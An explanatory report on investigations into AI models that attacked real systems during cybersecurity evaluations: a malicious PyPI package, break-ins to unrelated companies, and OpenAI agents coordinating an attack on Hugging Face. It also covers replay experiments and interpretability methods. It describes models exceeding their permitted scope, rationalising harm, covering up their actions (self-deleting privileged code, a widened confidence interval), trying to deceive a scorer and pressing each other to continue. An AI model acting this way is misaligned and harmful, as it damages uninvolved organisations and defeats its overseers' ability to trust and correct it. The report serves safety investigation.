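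Claude Mythos 5's task was to hack a fictional company. It read in a document that one of the company's users regularly installed a Python package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model spent most of the session trying to get a PyPI account, then published a malicious package under that name for the user to install. Fifteen real systems installed it, all probably run by security vendors that scan new software. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

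An internal research model of similar ability lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched the internet for the machine and broke into an unrelated company's system. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as that of its fictional target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to abort the task. A fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the aborts from working, and the model eventually broke into a third party's machine.

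Anthropic found the first three incidents on 24 July, a day after it began searching 141,006 evaluation runs. The search relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts that included the Opus 4.6 run, from January. Staff found these in August while assembling material for an outside investigation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A developer can replay only the sessions it finds, and the Opus 4.6 run had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

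### The July diagnosis

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first public account, appeared on 30 July and described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompts had told the models that there was no internet, so the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. On this view, the attacks were mainly mistakes and the remedy was better containment.

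The evidence for this came mostly from the chain of thought. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation, because it did not recognise the authorities behind the site's security certificates and because the system clock showed 2026, although both the authorities and the date were genuine.

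Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, was the only one to stop once it recognised that a target was real. The company said this was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also pointed to two faults in the models themselves, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It left open whether the models had worked out that they were on the real internet. By September, after the replays, Anthropic had concluded that both faults were present, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 incident the most worrying of the four.

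### Judging the same evidence out of context

The researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet. They showed fresh copies of the model the tool results from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the results as real. In its original reasoning, the model had clearly treated only three results as real, which Anthropic puts at 1%. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

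The two figures are not fully comparable, because the copies had to answer a question that the working model could ignore. But this explains little of the gap, since even among the results that the working model judged in its original reasoning, it judged only about 1.5% to be real.

A more serious difference is that the copies did not see the prompt, which included the false statement that there was no internet access. A reader who trusted that statement would reasonably need stronger evidence to conclude that a system was real. Part of the gap may therefore come from Anthropic's error rather than bias in the model. Showing the copies the original prompt with each result would help separate the two.

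The researchers also cut the transcript at many points, inserted a message from a human asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and sampled the model's answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, at about action 70 of 1,881, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to 88% of its answers. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when the model published the package, at about action 1,400.

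The false prompt can't easily explain this decline, because the model had read the prompt before it gave any of these answers, and the evidence that the internet was real grew as the session went on. Anthropic takes the early answers as a sign that the model knowingly accepted a risk of harm when it chose its plan. It takes the later answers as a sign that the model's own context then biased its reading of the evidence.

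Compaction also affected the answers. The rate fell to near zero after the first compaction, at about action 870, and jumped to about 40% after the second, at about action 1,690. An investigator who questioned the model only once could therefore get a very different impression depending on whether she did so before or after a compaction.

Describing the question as a private note that no operator would read also raised the share of answers admitting possible harm, from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some risk, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that the environment was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it gave a 5% probability that its target was real. When the questioner pointed out that it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1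 or 2%.

Anthropic points out that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of what the model believes. But they don't show which answer was honest, or that the model set out to deceive anyone. The researchers found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, although its activations weakly suggested doubts it had not expressed.

### Changing the evidence and the instructions

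If a false belief caused the attack, weakening the belief should have made the attack less likely. The researchers tested this from two points: action 58, when the model was still exploring its surroundings, and action 67, when it was about to commit to uploading the package. They edited the preceding turn, or inserted a new one, to add signs that the system was real or simulated, such as real or fake certificate details. They then let the model continue for five turns.

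At action 67, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of replays without the added signs of a real system and 88% with them. But it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays either way. At action 58, it did so in 74% to 89% of replays, depending on the condition. In one replay, the model wrote that it seemed to be looking at the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

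This result is strong evidence that the model didn't simply make a mistake, but the cues may have changed its beliefs less than the 88% suggests. When the researchers asked at the end of the replays whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the model acknowledged that they might in 17% of replays with added signs of a real system, 10% with no edit and 3% with signs of a simulation. The margins of error for the first two figures overlap. The model was much more willing to mention that a target might be real than to accept that it might be harming someone.

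The model did behave differently after a blunter edit, in which the researchers added one line to a tool result saying that the server was a "live host on the public internet", not an emulated service or a replica. The model then never continued the upload by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

Whether the target was real therefore made some difference to Mythos 5, since it would otherwise have ignored the added line. But if it had only been mistaken, it should have become more cautious as the signs of a real system accumulated. It carried on until the evidence was conclusive, which fits Anthropic's description of it as reckless. The line may also have worked because the model read it as a hint from the organisers that the host was off limits, since network software does not usually report that a host isn't a replica.

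The researchers also inserted a user message reminding the model that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope. When this message came last in the context, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. The figure fell to 55% with one turn of the model's own activity after the message, 45% with two and 40% with three. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. The researchers found the same pattern in the other two incidents they studied in depth. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action because it has already been following it.

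The steep decline may partly reflect how the test worked. If the turns after the reminder came from the original recording, the transcript showed the model carrying on as if it had not been reminded. The model may have inferred that the instruction did not apply, or it may have continued the pattern. A reminder in a live run might work for longer, because the model could respond to it immediately. In either case, the effect of an edit placed just before the harmful step is weak evidence of whether the same sentence in the original prompt would have prevented an attack many hours later.

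### The model that stopped by itself

The research model had spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It assumed that neighbouring machines on the network were other contestants' targets, tried to break into several and gained access to one. At action 1,238 it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and ended the attack, which was the best behaviour Anthropic reported in July.

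When the researchers resampled from that point and let the model take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of replays. The original run had been a lucky one. An investigator who tried to confirm the stop with a few replays would probably not have seen it at all. If each replay shows a behaviour with probability p, the chance that n independent replays all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, she needs

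(1 − 0.055)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.945 ≈ 53 replays.

With ten replays, she would miss it 57% of the time. The researchers chose this point because the model had stopped there, so some gap between the original run and the replays was also to be expected. Investigators usually pick moments when something remarkable happened, and such outcomes tend to be rarer in replays.

The low rate does not show how long the attack would otherwise have lasted. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions and a 95% chance within about 530. But if a model that continues at one point tends to continue at the next, the attack could have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

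The researchers also edited the replays to test what made the model back off. When they replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one, or made other identifying details look fake, the model never backed off. This is limited evidence that the edits mattered, because at the original rate of 5.5%, the model would never back off in 53 replays 5% of the time by chance. Prefilling the model's reasoning produced a much larger contrast. The model backed off every time when the prefill was a statement that the situation was real, and never when it was a statement that the internet was simulated. A neutral prefill raised the rate to 14%, so these two results should be compared with 14% rather than 5.5%.

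The research model's wrong conclusion that the internet was simulated was typical, unlike its decision to stop. It reached that conclusion in 75% of replays of the testing period. Separate copies that saw each piece of evidence alone took 66% of it to be real, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. This gap is much smaller than for Mythos 5, partly because the comparison covers only the period when the research model was actively considering the question. The research model was also more candid than Mythos 5. When asked whether its reading of the evidence had been biased, it at least partly agreed in every answer and fully agreed in 60%.

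Much of the model's behaviour seems to have come from having no acceptable way to give up. When the replayed evidence showed unambiguously that the internet was real, the model attacked nobody, but it always looked for another, simulated target. The researchers then changed the instructions to let it end the task without penalty by issuing a command and giving a valid reason. With this change, it gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was down. In replays that began later, when it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time.

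The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to stop during its actual run, making eight attempts to abort. Anthropic has not yet resampled that incident, but it could still run the January checkpoint and question it. The model always answered that it was authorised to attack the systems. Unlike the other two models that broke into unrelated systems, it never described its targets as simulated.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

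Opus 4.7 wrote openly that it had found a real website with real users. When the researchers questioned it at several points during the attack, it agreed in 89% of answers that the company was real, but in 75% it also said it had permission to access the system. It usually guessed that the organisers had arranged this with the company, because the site was reachable from the exercise network and had the right name.

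For this model, the researchers therefore varied the evidence about permission as well as the evidence that the target was real:

| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned, or tried to bypass a login | Left the company alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 31.3% |
| Domain record of a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Notice from the site that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 77.1% |
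| User message that access is prohibited | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Adding more evidence that the company was real made no difference, as expected if the model already believed it was. Evidence that the model lacked permission cut the share of replays with any action against the company from 69% to 23%, and with an explicit prohibition, no replays contained an attack. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays per condition. If so, a result of zero is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

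The model made a careless mistake about what it was permitted to do. Only 1.5% of replays included any reasoning about who owned the site or whether the model was allowed to attack it. When the researchers asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that it did not.

These results support one of the measures Anthropic adopted in August. Prompts for such tests should now state what is in scope and give limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If the model does have internet access, the description is false and can mislead it about its surroundings, but the instruction still applies.

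### How much weight the replays can bear

In replays that ran for several turns, another Claude model generated the tool results. Anthropic acknowledges that neither these results nor the inserted evidence can perfectly match the original environment, and that the mismatch may have made the models behave unusually. The researchers also used language models to grade most of the outputs and could not check every grade by hand. They trust comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, because errors from the grader or the simulated environment should affect both conditions.

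By that standard, the effect of the scope reminder on Mythos 5 is better established than the 5.5% rate for the research model. An error in that rate would substantially change the number of replays an investigator needs. For the same 95% chance of seeing a stop, she would need 99 replays if the true rate were 3%, but only 29 if it were 10%.

Another limit is that every replay started partway through a session. The model saw many turns of its own earlier behavior, some of it already harmful, and may simply have continued that behavior. The replays show how likely the next step was from a given point, but not how often Mythos 5 would have reached that point from the start.

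To study that, the researchers built simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, and ran the model on them from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and newer Claude models did so less often. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke misbehaviour. The result is also hard to compare with the incident, because these environments were simulated and a model that called them fake was correct.

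In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for its own capture-the-flag test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 complete runs, or 21%. The task and setup were different, so this rate can't be used to estimate how often the PyPI attack would recur, but it shows that Mythos 5 seriously overreached in more than one session.

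Anthropic still gives most weight to the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is a little surprising, since the July diagnosis came from relying on the chain of thought. Replays have the advantage of not depending on the model to explain itself, but their results are sensitive to details of the setup. Anthropic also reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

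### Looking for a cause in training

To find the source of the biased reasoning, the researchers measured it in models going back to the Claude 4 series. They wrote 12 scenarios designed to provoke it, ran each five times, and had another model score the severity from 1 to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, worse than its predecessor Mythos Preview (about 2.4) but better than most older models (4.5 to 5.9). The tendency therefore predates Mythos 5, and its severity in the incident remains hard to explain.

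They also searched the records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The share of practice sessions in which Mythos 5 showed mild forms of arguing its way around rules fell from 3.4% early in this stage to 2.0% near the end. If this stage had taught the model to do this, the share should have risen. The most common form was an argument that the tests would not check for a violation.

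The closest match to the incident occurred in about 0.025% of sessions, in which Mythos 5 took a reckless or dishonest action and justified it by noting that the environment was simulated. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card because it was in "a sandbox anyway". These sessions came mostly from flawed computer-use tasks in which the intended solution was unavailable, and the behaviour became less common during training. The model was right that these tasks were simulated, and Anthropic suspects that so much practice in simulated settings may lead models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure.

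The company probably did make Mythos 5 worse by leaving out training tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the model could earn a reward only by accepting failure. It had trained one version with early forms of these tasks and one without. It released the second because employees found it more usable and safety tests showed only a small difference, a choice it now considers a mistake. In a later experiment, the researchers resumed training from a midway checkpoint with a wider range of these tasks. The average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

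That experiment applied the logic of a counterfactual edit to training, and was possible only because the company still had the intermediate checkpoint. It identifies something that reduces biased reasoning, but not what caused that reasoning. The two original versions are also an imperfect comparison because the released version's training also penalised unnecessary questions, which may have made it less inclined to stop and check whether a target was in scope.

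Anthropic also deliberately trained a different model on 80 tasks that were open to cheating, and in simulations that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked third parties. This shows that such training can produce similar behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5. In the real training records, the mild forms of biased reasoning did not reliably correlate with models' scores on the 12 scenarios. The mix of tasks also differed between models, so the researchers could not isolate a single cause.

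### What outsiders can check

Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can build on its analysis. Anyone can compare the company's account with the model's output, or give the transcript to another model and see how that model continues it. Repeating the replays is harder, because outsiders can't download Mythos 5. Anthropic announced in July that it would lightly redact the transcript, so the published tokens may not match the originals exactly. It withheld the other transcripts at that time to protect the affected organisations.

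The main outside check is an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR gets wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and can interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR will also examine the Opus 4.6 incident, which Anthropic had studied only briefly.

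METR does not appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026. In October, it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate and fairly brief assessment. That review is based only on Anthropic's internal risk report of August, so it doesn't independently test the replay results.

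## Reading a model's activations on incident transcripts

Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5 had registered its targets as real while writing that they were simulated. A model that hides its doubts may act just like one that has none, so the researchers used white-box methods, which examine the network's internal numbers as well as its output.

Investigators start with a teacher-forced pass over the transcript and save what each layer computes. For every token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. The tools described here take that list at a chosen layer, often about two-thirds of the way through the network, and convert it into a form people can interpret. The pass has to use the context the model had at each step. For Mythos 5, that context changed at both compactions.

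### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the pair to minimise the average error

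‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the activation, V(h) the description and R the reconstructor. The error is small only if the description carries most of the information in the activation. Their NLAs account for 60 to 80% of the variation in activations, on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores zero.

This training rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not the descriptions are true. The descriptions are readable because both models start as copies of the model under study and are first trained on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. Opus wrote those summaries under instructions to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, so some of an NLA's style comes from Opus's guesses.

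The descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring tokens. They could test this only for claims about the text, because nobody has known correct answers for claims about what a model believes.

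An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to cover more than roughly 10,000 tokens of a transcript. An investigator with a million-token session could read about 1% of it and might miss the relevant part. In one blackmail test, researchers sampled 50 tokens per response, and the NLA detected the model's suspicion of being tested less often than the model wrote it in its response. The NLA's output showed no sign of the suspicion even for tokens right next to where the model had written it. Failing to find something with an NLA is therefore weak evidence that it is absent.

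### Scoring activations against a list of words

The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a particular word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 Anthropic paper, describes how to build one. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude writes short passages that lead up to the word without using it. The researchers run the model on these passages and average its activations at the last token. They then compute a template for each word w:

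t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average activation for that word, μ is the average for all the passages, and Σ describes how activations vary. The small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. Subtracting μ removes what all the words have in common, and dividing by Σ reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot. Multiplying the template by a new activation gives the word's score.

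A score leaves less room for invention than a paragraph, but it has no context, so a high score for "perhaps" doesn't show what the doubt is about. The lens is also imprecise. Even at the last layer, the word the model wrote next was among the ten highest-scoring words only 67% of the time. The researchers removed from the list a few words that scored highly on many transcripts where they seemed irrelevant.

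The same paper introduces a related tool for single tokens, the Jacobian lens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, says the lens will probably be useful but limited in model forensics. It could, for example, help investigators generate hypotheses about unusual behaviour.

### Features and attribution

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks an activation down into a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers label these directions, called features or latents, by looking at the text on which each is most active, so a label such as "concealment" is their interpretation. According to a post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site, even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or word choice.

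Attribution helps investigators decide which of these to examine. It estimates each feature's contribution to a recorded output from the feature's strength a and the effect of a tiny change in that strength on the output's probability p:

attribution ≈ a × ∂ log p / ∂a

A feature can be strongly active and still have an attribution close to zero if the output barely depends on it. The software can estimate this dependence for every feature at once, which is much faster than removing them one by one. But the estimate is extrapolated from a tiny change, and removing a feature completely may have a different effect.

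### Steering as a causal test

To find out whether a representation affects behaviour, researchers steer the model. They add a vector v to the activation while the model runs, and resample:

h → h + α‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The strength α sets the size of the push relative to the activation, and a negative α reverses the push. Any large push can disrupt a model, so a random vector of the same size is a useful control.

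Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude Opus 4.6 with an edited NLA description. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, rebuilt activations from both versions, and used the difference as the steering vector. Applying this vector at one token of the prompt produced more odd numbers than applying a random vector did. This is good evidence that the model's knowledge of the reward influenced its choice, but the result is fragile. The original behaviour depended on details of the prompt and even on rounding, and did not seem to recur on Anthropic's public API.

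Steering results can be hard to interpret, and an investigator who tries only one steering strength could easily get the direction of the effect wrong. The Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model, describes steering it on a transcript where it had searched a computer's running processes for credentials. Weakening a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" made the model stick to ordinary methods. Moderately strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model refused more often. On some other transcripts, moderate strengthening increased the misbehaviour before refusals took over at higher strengths. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky idea and the fact that it is bad.

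### Looking for unspoken doubts in Mythos 5

Anthropic used the template lens on sentences in which Mythos 5 had described its environment as simulated. Words of uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps", had elevated scores at 11.6% of token positions, though the model had not written any such words there. The rate in a matched control was 8.2%, so by that measure about 70% of the elevated positions would have occurred without any special doubt. The rest may not concern the simulation either, since a model can be sure that a payment page is fake but unsure whether the page will accept a card number.

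Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the NLA descriptions contained a signal that the environment was real. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, while the NLA described a real Stripe page that had just loaded. Anthropic excluded cases where the surrounding text questioned whether the environment was real, so these descriptions weren't simply repeating nearby words.

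Descriptions that use the word "real" may still not reflect what the model believed. "Real" can also mean that something works, as in another description that called a cryptocurrency wallet "real, funded, and completely unauthenticated". The verbalizer could also have added the word. It normally begins as a copy of the model under study, and it isn't given the rest of the transcript, including the false statement that there was no internet access. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 in a similar position judged most of the tool results to be real. So if an activation contained only the idea of a Stripe page, a verbalizer might well describe the page as real. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbalizer could infer more than an activation contains, though they think that giving it only one activation makes this harder.

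Anthropic gives no matched control for the 19%. It also doesn't state how many tokens it examined per action, and more tokens mean more chances of a false alarm. If it examined 50 and counted an action when any one of them gave the signal, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per token would flag 18% of actions. Anthropic's later simulated exercises, where Mythos 5 would be right to call its environment fake, could in principle serve as a control. If the NLA described those environments as real about as often, the 19% would be weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

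The researchers also applied the NLA to 2,430 follow-up answers in which Mythos 5 described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. They found stable signs of rationalisation in 103 of them, or 4%. They counted an answer if at least ten tokens showed such signs in at least three of five repeated NLA runs. Repeating the runs filters out one-off inventions, but not consistent misreadings by the verbalizer.

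In some of the descriptions, the model was "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this has a benign reading. The description may only restate the text, because the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and it would probably have continued its attack afterwards. An honest but mistaken model could produce the same signal.

In the internal research model, Anthropic found stable signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers where the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway, and in none of the answers where it acknowledged that the targets were real and stopped. This difference doesn't rule out the benign reading, because an answer that announces a stop contains no argument for continuing that an NLA could restate. A better comparison would use answers that argue for continuing when continuing is justified. The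 size of the comparison group also matters, since a small one could easily contain no cases by chance.

The NLA consistently showed rationalisation at one point in the research model's original reasoning, after the model had established that its internet access was real. Anthropic found no evidence of hidden doubts elsewhere. Reading the activations therefore added little for this model, which readily admitted its bias when asked. It could add even less for Opus 4.7, because that model had openly written that its target was real. Anthropic reports no such readings for Opus 4.7.

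Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 results inconclusive on their own, but thinks they weakly suggest that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It notes that the model's contradictory answers to follow-up questions suggest the same thing. The two are not independent evidence, however, because some of the NLA results also come from follow-up answers. Before it discovered the incidents, Anthropic had reported in Mythos 5's system card that the model was internally aware that its reckless actions were transgressive. This makes an unspoken doubt more plausible, but a model can know that an action breaks a rule without knowing that the action's target is real.

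None of the white-box results Anthropic reports for the incident involves an intervention. Investigators could strengthen a "this is real" representation just before the model commits to uploading the package, then resample. If the model uploaded less often, that would show that strengthening the representation can reduce uploads. If the upload rate stayed the same, the result would be harder to interpret, because adding written signs of a real system hadn't changed the model's behaviour either.

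### What activations added in earlier cases

The Mythos Preview system card describes two cover-ups in internal coding sessions with earlier versions of that model. In one, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which held the answer to its task, but it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted that answer without disclosing what had happened, and widened its confidence interval to make the figure look "tight but not implausibly tight". The chain of thought was enough to establish that the model was concealing what it had done.

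The activations helped with the earlier question of whether the model had meant to find the answer. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating and privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. This is consistent with the model finding the answer by accident and then covering that up. However, the absence of concerning features can't prove that the search was innocent, for the same reason that the absence of a signal from an NLA can't.

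In the other session, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It planted code in a configuration file that would run with higher privileges, and designed the code to remove itself afterwards. It wrote that the self-removal would keep later file comparisons clean. While it ran the clean-up commands, features for strategic manipulation were active, and the verbalizer described a "cleanup to avoid detection". Here the readings both added to the written reasoning and contradicted it.

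The card reports no steering on either transcript, so the features may have responded to the code's resemblance to malware. Code that gains privileges and deletes itself looks like malware whatever its author intends. *Template lens*, an anonymous 2026 release for the open model Qwen3.6-27B, acknowledges the same limitation, in that its 62 deception-related words can't yet distinguish talking about deception from deceiving. Distinguishing them would require examples with matched content and different intent. For the clean-up commands, a suitable match would be an authorised administrator's script that does the same thing.

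A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 as the result and didn't mention the discrepancy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to deception in the NLA descriptions, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. They concluded from this that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The descriptions also suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. Attribution on SAE features supported this, showing that the earlier answer contributed more than the tool's output.

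Claude Opus 4.5's invented search results, described earlier, show why the choice of concept matters. A feature for deception could have been active whether the model was protecting Anthropic or ignoring what it took for a prompt injection. A signal for "prompt injection" would distinguish the two explanations much better. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows that such a signal can be read in another model. The Jacobian lens picked up "injection" as Claude Sonnet 4.5 read suspicious search results.

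Sometimes investigators can confirm a reading without steering. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions described the user as really a Russian speaker long before the model wrote any Russian, and in one case before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

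OpenAI went further in testing causes in its work on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. It found a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o, which does not write out its reasoning before it answers. Investigators had no chain of thought to read, so activations could add more than they did for Mythos 5.

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how earlier work began by comparing the model before and after the harmful training and selecting the latents whose activity had changed most. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that several of the latents that became more active after training on bad advice related to misaligned personas, and several that became less active related to a helpful assistant.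 The researchers found causal links between both groups and the model's behaviour. This comparison requires both checkpoints, whereas attribution can work with one model and a recorded output, which is closer to what an investigator has after an incident.

### When the tools no longer fit the model

A tool that works on one checkpoint may mislead an investigator on another. Features, templates and NLAs all depend on how a particular model represents each concept. Another model may represent a concept differently or have activation vectors of a different length. Versions of the same model tend to have more in common. OpenAI trained its SAE on the base version of GPT-4o and used it to study fine-tuned versions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw good transfer between fine-tuned versions, but write that they "did not study this carefully".

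The Mythos Preview system card reports that the effects of individual features on behaviour often changed during training, so a feature with the same label could do something different in a later checkpoint. This made it hard for Anthropic to explain changes in behaviour by changes in feature activity. In some cases, a plain text search of the training data for telltale phrases or commands was more informative.

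The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of checkpoint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the supposed biases of the system that scored its answers. An NLA fitted just before the middle of the network revealed this motive. The output of another, fitted two-thirds of the way through, often referred to individual biases but not to the motive.

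A provider can archive its tools alongside the checkpoint, or fit new ones when an incident is discovered. The main training stage of an NLA for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, and the largest models would need far more. The 175-word template lens for Qwen3.6-27B, a model of the same size, took about 13 minutes on one GPU. An investigator who has only the weights can therefore build a simple lens quickly, but an NLA is worth archiving in advance.

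Before an investigator relies on an inherited tool, she can test it on text whose content she knows. A template lens should still give high scores to the right words, and an NLA should reconstruct most of each activation. If they do, the readings probably still reflect the content, but she would have to repeat any steering experiments on the checkpoint involved in the incident.

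## The Hugging Face attack: an investigation without the main model

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their report on 26 August. They could establish in detail what the agents had done and written, but they couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the activity to test why it had acted that way.

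### From unsolvable tasks to an attack

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a given vulnerability to retrieve a flag from a piece of software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, switched off its usual cyber safeguards, and meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

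Agents that were stuck began leaving messages for each other on the server they installed software packages from. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. They soon worked out how to compute the flags, but believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so they could have submitted the flags they computed. Instead, they looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

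Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests on 20 July, a day after a security alert. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. The rest ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 (IM1). OpenAI had trained IM1 to be persistent and to work with other agents.

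### What nobody could test

OpenAI had cut off access to IM1 by the time the investigators arrived at the end of July. In an update to its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". It told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use the model either. The lack of access ruled out resampling, counterfactual edits and any analysis of IM1's activations.

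Counterfactual edits could have helped settle what the agents were looking for from Hugging Face. OpenAI said in its July statement that they were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that most were more interested in how the scorer worked. They had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, and they found the two motives hard to separate.

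With IM1, the investigators could have cut these transcripts just before each agent joined the attack, added a statement that the scorer checked only the flag, and resampled. If most agents had then submitted their flags, that would have suggested that the false belief about the scorer was a major cause. If the agents had still joined at the same rate, the investigators would have had to look for another cause.

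The influence of other agents is just as uncertain. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part, but they read the same messages and responded to each other, so they aren't 533 independent trials. OpenAI describes one agent that recognised it lacked permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Resampling with and without that message would have shown how much difference it made.

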